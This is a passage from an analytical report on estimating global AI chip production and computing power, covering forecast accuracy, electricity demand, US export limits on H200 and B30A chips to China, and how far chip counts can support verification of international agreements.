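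The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's figures. The lower number for the end of 2026 is based on the assumption that makers add no more per quarter in the second half of the year than their first-half average. The higher number is based on the assumption that additions grow 2.5-fold over the year.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Based on Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | About 7 million |
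| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 42–53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | – |

The forecast has held up well, though the actual total will probably exceed it at the end of 2026. Its accuracy for 2025 was partly luck. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold that year, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, but Dean's starting total was too high, which offset most of this error. Dean put the stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million, while Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Google total only 1.6 million. Part of that gap comes from older chips and other makers, which Epoch AI does not count for those years.

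One of Dean's main assumptions has already failed. Dean thought logic wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the following three years, but less than a year later SemiAnalysis was calling them the main bottleneck. Dean expected wafers to limit growth after 2027, slowing the annual increase in production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold, but that slowdown may now come earlier.

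The scenario's own team, AI Futures Project, also checked the forecast in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that growth in computing power was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Overall, progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The supply of chips seems to have been easier to forecast than what AI developers would achieve with them.

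### From chips to electricity

Electricity forecasters can use the same chip counts. If $N_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$, $w_i$ the power rating of each and $o$ an allowance for everything else in the data centre, the power needed is

$$P = o \times \sum_i N_i w_i$$

Epoch AI calculated that the chips in its first world total would draw over 10 gigawatts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so data centres would need more than 20 gigawatts to run all the chips at full power. Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because new chips are more efficient. A B300 draws about 550 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 watts for an H100.

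In a 2025 commentary in the journal *Joule*, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao used packaging capacity instead. He estimated how many accelerators TSMC's CoWoS lines could support and multiplied that number by the chips' power ratings. He found that AI could need 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025, nearly half of all data-centre power use excluding cryptocurrency mining. This agrees well with Epoch AI's figures, which rely mostly on revenue and prices. Both estimates are closer to the hardware's maximum power draw than to its average, because chips don't always run at full power and some of those sold were not yet installed.

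Dean's electricity forecast was less accurate than the forecast of computing power. It was 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025 because Dean assumed that each H100-equivalent added that year would need only 750 watts, including cooling and other equipment. Doubling a B300's chip power to cover that equipment gives about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. If Dean's forecasts of 29 gigawatts for 2026 and 62 gigawatts for 2027 have the same problem, they are also too low for the number of chips.

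Analysts can also use chip supply to check whether other electricity forecasts are realistic. In 2025, the consultancy London Economics International compared chip supply with US grid operators' and utilities' forecasts of data-centre electricity demand. The growth they expected by 2030 would have required about 90% of the world's new chip supply, although the United States accounts for less than half of global chip demand. The consultancy concluded that the forecasts were too high. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, so adding up the requests can count that project more than once.

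The check is useful, but its conclusion depends on the US share of AI chips and the total chip supply, which are both uncertain. The United States has a larger share of AI chips than of chips in general, and Epoch AI estimates from customs data that it has accounted for 72% of AI computing power since 2022. Chip supply may also exceed what analysts expected in 2025. If it turned out 30% larger, as TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity did compared with the SemiWiki forecast, the same data centres would need about 69% of it instead of 90%, which would be high but possible. Double-counted requests would still be a good reason to doubt the forecasts.

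### How far ahead the forecasts are useful

Supply forecasts are most useful for about a year ahead, because TSMC and the memory makers can't add much capacity in that time beyond what they are already building. The packaging forecasts made one year ahead were off by about 15% at most. At two years, errors of 30% or more are likely, because companies can respond to high prices by building new production lines. But only a few forecasts are old enough to check, and all of them come from a period of rapidly rising demand.

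Forecasts more than two years ahead depend heavily on assumptions about growth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the *AI 2027* work, cites an AI Futures Project projection that AI computing would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. That is seven times Dean's figure for the end of 2027, so power use would have to almost double every year for three more years. The 435 gigawatts would also equal about a third of the total US generating capacity that Dean projected for 2027.

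A forecast based on supply also assumes that customers will buy everything the factories can make. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.9-fold, which would take it from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3.7 trillion in 2028. The cloud companies' spending has been growing by about 70% a year, which would support growth of about 2.2-fold in computing power. If investment fell, packaging lines could sit idle, which a forecast based on capacity alone would not predict.

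To forecast AI progress, analysts must also estimate how much of the world's stock the leading developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the computing power running worldwide. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world stock, so a forecast that applied the world growth rate to OpenAI would have been too low.

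Such rapid growth can't continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two largest AI developers start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips.

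## Whether the estimates are good enough for export controls and international agreements

An estimate of the world's AI computing power can be off by 25% and still be useful to a forecaster. Governments often need more precision, because they have to decide whether a particular company or country has broken a limit.

### The US limit on H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

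Two of the conditions depend on figures for sales or production. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any US orders for its advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

The exporter has to tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped in the United States. Outsiders have to estimate that number. Two think tanks did so, in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). (IFP is the Institute for Progress.)

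| Step | IFP | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold | 2.1 million | 2 million |
| Share used in the United States | 75% | 85% |
| Limit on exports to China, at 50% | 787,500 | 850,000 |

The two limits are close partly because both start from Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers and assume that about half were H200s. Epoch AI counts H100s and H200s together, so the H200 share is a guess. IFP's method would give a limit of 645,000 if H200s made up 40% of Hoppers, and 970,000 if they made up 60%.

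That range is too wide to show whether BIS has kept to its own rule. In November 2026 a House committee released records of licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). IFP's central estimate of the limit for both companies' chips is 817,000, and CNAS's is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. The approvals are 8% above IFP's estimate but 1% below CNAS's. AMD's chip also has its own limit, perhaps 30,000, so whether BIS kept to the rule also depends on how many of the approved chips were AMD's.

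BIS has Nvidia's own count, so outside estimates are useful to it mainly as a check for large misstatements. They could expose a claim that Nvidia had shipped 4 million H200s in the United States, but not a count that was only 10% too high. Even an exact count might not keep exports within the limit, since CNAS points out that the administration can approve exports above it.

#### Exported, sold or delivered

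Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to October and planned no more shipments (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips.

But Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Nvidia sent those chips under the new licences, they probably count towards the limit, even though most don't appear in its reported sales to China. Together the two figures total about 690,000 chips, or fewer if they overlap. That is below IFP's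 central limit but above the 645,000 that would apply if H200s were 40% of Hoppers.

The timing is also odd, because in July Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). If both accounts are right, most of the 600,000 chips reached Hong Kong in less than four months.

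### Do H200s for China use up American capacity?

BIS did not explain how to judge the second condition, so IFP proposed a method that treats chips Nvidia already had in stock differently from chips it would have to make.

For existing stock, IFP found little public evidence of harm to US customers. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But rental prices for H200s rose during 2025, and some US companies might have bought the chips at the price Nvidia offered Chinese buyers, though only Nvidia and its customers know whether any would have.

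IFP thinks new H200 production almost certainly takes capacity from US customers. An H200 needs six memory stacks, and a B200 needs eight of the same type. If memory is the scarce part, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. The table adds the same calculation for packaging and logic, using the wafer figures from earlier sections and counting a B200 as about 2.3 H200s.

| Scarce input | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost per unit China gains |
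|---|---|---|
| Memory | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| Packaging | 52,000–59,000 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Logic wafers | 48,000 | 1.1 |

The United States loses more computing power than China gains, whichever input is scarce. These are maximum losses, because they are calculated on the assumption that suppliers can't make any more of the scarce input. The packaging figure is the least certain, because the two chips use different forms of CoWoS.

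Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, which needed about 36 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using its component estimates to evaluate the licence condition. In those estimates, the four largest American designers used 97% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2025. At 2026 volumes, the other 3% would be about 32 million gigabytes a quarter, almost enough for all the H200s. An error of three percentage points could therefore change whether the H200s appear to have needed memory that those designers would otherwise have used, and Epoch AI's estimates are much less precise than that. The estimates also end in December 2025, before Nvidia made the chips.

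Supplier statements are better evidence than component estimates of whether new H200s displace other chips. All three big memory makers said they had sold their HBM output through 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Rubins. A shortage that severe is enough to conclude, without an exact count, that new H200s displace other chips. CNAS went further and called the condition "impossible to credibly meet". Component estimates would matter more if supply and demand were nearly balanced, but they would also be least conclusive then.

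Better estimates might not have changed the decisions to approve H200 exports to China. The Information reported that Kessler had pushed staff to approve them, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says the review took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions.

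### The argument over the B30A

In October 2025 the US government was reportedly considering whether to allow exports of a more powerful chip, the B30A. Nvidia designed it for China, with half the speed of a B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress argued against selling it and based much of its case on production estimates.

IFP estimated from Nvidia's revenue and prices that the company produced the equivalent of 2.31 million B300s in 2025. It divided that by 63%, Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity, to get 3.67 million for all American designers. For 2026, it assumed the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips would grow 2.3-fold, which led to a total of 6.89 million. It estimated that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000.

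If the United States gets 75% of American production and China gets none, the US advantage in new computing power is 6.89 million × 75% ÷ 167,000, or 31 to 1. The advantage shrinks quickly once China can buy American chips.

| Scenario for 2026, with fixed chip supply | US advantage |
|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 |
| Smuggling of 4% of US chips | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's output | 3.3 |
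| China buys 45% of Nvidia's output | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all US designers' output | 0.9 |

An error in the estimate of American production hardly affects this argument. If production were 25% lower, the advantage without exports would fall to 23, but the advantage with China buying 26% of Nvidia's output would fall only from 3.3 to 3.2, because China would get fewer chips too.

The choice of unit changes the result more than any counting error found for Nvidia's chips. IFP counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s, but by 8-bit speed it equals about 2.5. In a separate analysis of Hopper exports, IFP put the US advantage over China in computing power, without exports or smuggling, at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether it rated Blackwells by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

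IFP's weakest assumption was about demand. It took the 26% from China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls, and thought Chinese import restrictions would probably be short-lived or limited. A year later, Beijing was still holding back most H200s. Licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The B30A would have been more attractive to Chinese buyers than the H200, but analysts can't use a forecast of factory output, however accurate, to predict what Beijing will allow.

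Supporters of sales argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei. They said selling B30As to these companies would take customers from Huawei, leaving it with less money to improve its chips, and would help Nvidia keep its place in the Chinese market. IFP replied that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would sell every chip it made anyway. IFP also expected Beijing to guarantee Huawei customers by keeping American chips out of some sectors.

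The evidence since then mostly favours IFP's reply, at least in the short run. Huawei said in September 2026 that it still could not meet demand. The reply would be weaker if Huawei's output caught up with demand, because Huawei would then lose sales when it lost customers. In November 2026 Nvidia still could not sell Blackwells to China.

### When the estimate of Huawei's output matters

Estimates of Huawei's 2026 production differ several-fold, but how much that matters depends on the policy question. The table repeats IFP's calculation with different estimates. Like IFP, it adds 50% for other Chinese designers.

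| Source for Huawei's 2026 output | Chinese production (B300-equivalents) | US advantage without exports | US advantage if China buys 26% of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 93,000 | 56 | 3.5 |
| IFP's average | 167,000 | 31 | 3.3 |
| Bloomberg | 240,000 | 22 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 350,000 | 15 | 2.9 |

The estimates in the last column are close together because imported chips would far outnumber Chinese ones in every case. Any of these estimates is therefore good enough for judging whether large-scale B30A sales would greatly reduce the US advantage, but the difference between 15 and 56 matters a lot for judging how well the existing controls work.

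Claims about the H200 depend more on the choice of production estimate, because the volumes are smaller. CNAS averaged the SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg estimates and concluded that exports at the limit would be over twice what China could make in 2026. IFP put the ratio at about four. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents, the exports would only match Huawei's production.

Calling a shipment "small" can therefore be misleading. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. The 879,868 approved chips would have added less than 3% to the world's stock in mid-2026, but they would also have given China about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

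Estimates of Huawei's output help to measure the effect of each policy, but people who agree on an estimate can still disagree about what to do. A low estimate could mean that China is desperate enough for chips to pay smugglers well, and a high one could be a reason to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Agreements to limit or slow AI development

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would want to know that nobody was breaking the agreement in a secret data centre. Several researchers have proposed tracking chips for this purpose. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips keep records of the models they train for inspectors to check. The plan also requires monitoring the supply chain so that no one can collect a large number of untracked chips.

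*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, suggests an international registry to which makers and sellers would report each transfer of an AI chip. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that goes much further. It would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to those sites.

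All three proposals need a count of individual chips or their owners, which no estimate from revenue or wafers can supply. An estimated total could still help inspectors check whether the declared chips are all there. If $P$ is the computing power produced to date, $D$ the amount at declared sites, $S$ the amount in stock or in transit and $R$ the amount retired, then the amount missing is

$$U = P - D - S - R$$

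Even if inspectors knew $D$, $S$ and $R$ exactly, any error in $P$ would carry over in full to $U$. A 10% error in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million. The largest known data centre in March 2026 had 690,000, according to Epoch AI, so the error could hide almost three sites of that size. By mid-2026 the stock was about 31 million, so a 25% error would be nearly 8 million, enough for ten sites as large as Meta's Prometheus was in May.

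| What inspectors must not miss | H100-equivalents | Share of a 20 million stock |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site in March 2026 | 690,000 | 3.5% |
| Largest site in September 2024 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Cluster limit in the draft treaty | 16 | 0.00008% |

Inspectors would need an estimate of the world total with an error well below 3.5% to notice even the largest missing site. Epoch AI's total for Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells was 7% below Nvidia's figure, and Nvidia's chips are the easiest to estimate. The 90% interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so uncertainty about smuggling alone could hide the site. A world total therefore can't rule out a secret data centre, and an apparent gap wouldn't prove that one exists.

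Other evidence, such as satellite images, could reveal a large site. A data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwells would hold about 280,000 chips and need roughly 820 megawatts, including cooling, and that much cooling equipment is hard to hide. But a country could divide the chips among ten sites of 82 megawatts each, and Epoch AI's site database has poor coverage below 100 megawatts. Splitting the chips would make it harder to train one large model, though the chips could still run many copies of a smaller one.

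#### Old chips and new ones

A registry that began in 2027 would cover new chips but miss those already sold, which will probably total between 42 million and 53 million H100-equivalents by then. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up only 16% of the total after two years. The more an agreement slowed production, the longer untracked chips would remain a large share of the total and a concern for inspectors.

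Estimates are better suited to checking a limit on total production. If TSMC and the three big memory makers agreed to stop supplying accelerators, a large violation would probably show up in their revenue, orders for parts or use of packaging lines, but a small one would not. For example, 280,000 Blackwells would need about 18,400 CoWoS wafers, which is just over 1% of the 1.48 million forecast for 2026, and forecasts of that total differ by far more than 1%.

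Growth rates can also be more accurate than totals. If an analyst counts 15% too few chips every year, the error cancels out when comparing one year with the next. An agreement that limited growth to a certain percentage could therefore work despite a consistent error, but not if the analyst missed a change in prices or product mix.

### What better data would require

Governments could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring companies to report what they already know.

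| Who would report | What they would report | What analysts now have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC and other foundries | Wafers and working dies for each product | Die yield, which can change a count by 70% |
| TSMC and other packagers | CoWoS wafers and working packages for each customer | Customers' shares and packages per wafer |
| Memory makers | HBM stacks of each type sold to each customer | HBM prices and unused stock |
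| Chip designers | Units of each model by buyer and country | Selling prices, profit margins and product mix |

The reports could also be checked against one another. A designer that wanted to hide 280,000 Blackwells would have to account for 560,000 logic dies and more than 2.2 million memory stacks. Either at least one supplier would also have to file a false report, or the designer would have to claim the parts were defective or still in stock.

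An obvious way to hide chips is to report working ones as defective. If Nvidia's output in 2026 is 9.6 million GPUs, as Morgan Stanley forecasts, a packager that reported a yield of 96% when the true figure was 98% could conceal nearly 200,000 of them. Written reports would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to visit the packaging lines, count the rejected packages and watch the company destroy them.

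After chips leave the factory, a registry could use serial numbers to record each chip's owner and location, and inspectors could check a sample of the chips in a data centre against it. CNAS suggests that BIS require location verification for exported chips, and says that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the Chip Security Act, which aims to improve safeguards on exported AI chips.

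Some of the necessary legal rules already exist. The H200 rule requires exporters to report their US shipments and requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment. US rules also presume that advanced logic chips from unapproved designers are subject to export controls. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways in which foundries and packaging companies can overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. These measures make suppliers check their customers more carefully, but they don't produce a public count of chips.

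IFP lists questions that BIS could ask without a new law. BIS could ask TSMC how fully it is using the relevant production lines, and memory makers how much of their output they have already promised to customers. If an applicant can't supply the information, IFP suggests that BIS consider counting the uncertainty against approval, which would give companies a reason to disclose more.

### Secrecy, cost and evasion

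TSMC's customers would object that disclosing wafer orders would reveal their product plans to competitors. Companies could instead report privately, with governments publishing only totals, perhaps after a delay. But the private reports might still be made public later. The House committee used a provision of the export control law to publish companies' licence records, including the names of Chinese buyers, because it judged that keeping them secret would harm the national interest.

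Reports to the US government would not be enough for an international agreement, because China and the United States would have little reason to trust each other's totals. An inspectorate with staff from both countries could hold the detailed figures and announce only whether they are consistent. Both governments would still have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most closely guarded factories.

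The paperwork need not take much time. BIS expected the H200 rule to produce about 100 more licence applications a year and add only 28.3 hours to the total burden. That figure is a poor guide to the work a registry would require, because a registry would have to track millions of chips through resales, repairs and disposal. Inspecting factories would be easier because there are few of them, although the number is growing as Amkor, ASE and Intel take on more packaging.

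Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. Huawei apparently used another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front to get its nearly 3 million TSMC dies. TSMC could have reported the number of dies accurately and still named the wrong customer. More recently, the chairman of the House committee said that two buyers named in Nvidia's licence applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, looked like fronts for smuggling. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

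A registry could make such schemes harder if inspectors checked that buyers were real and that the chips stayed at their recorded locations. It would also have to cover Chinese factories. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is much smaller than Nvidia's output, but larger than what the largest known data centre held in May. Without inspections in China, a single year of unreported production could fill a secret site of that size.
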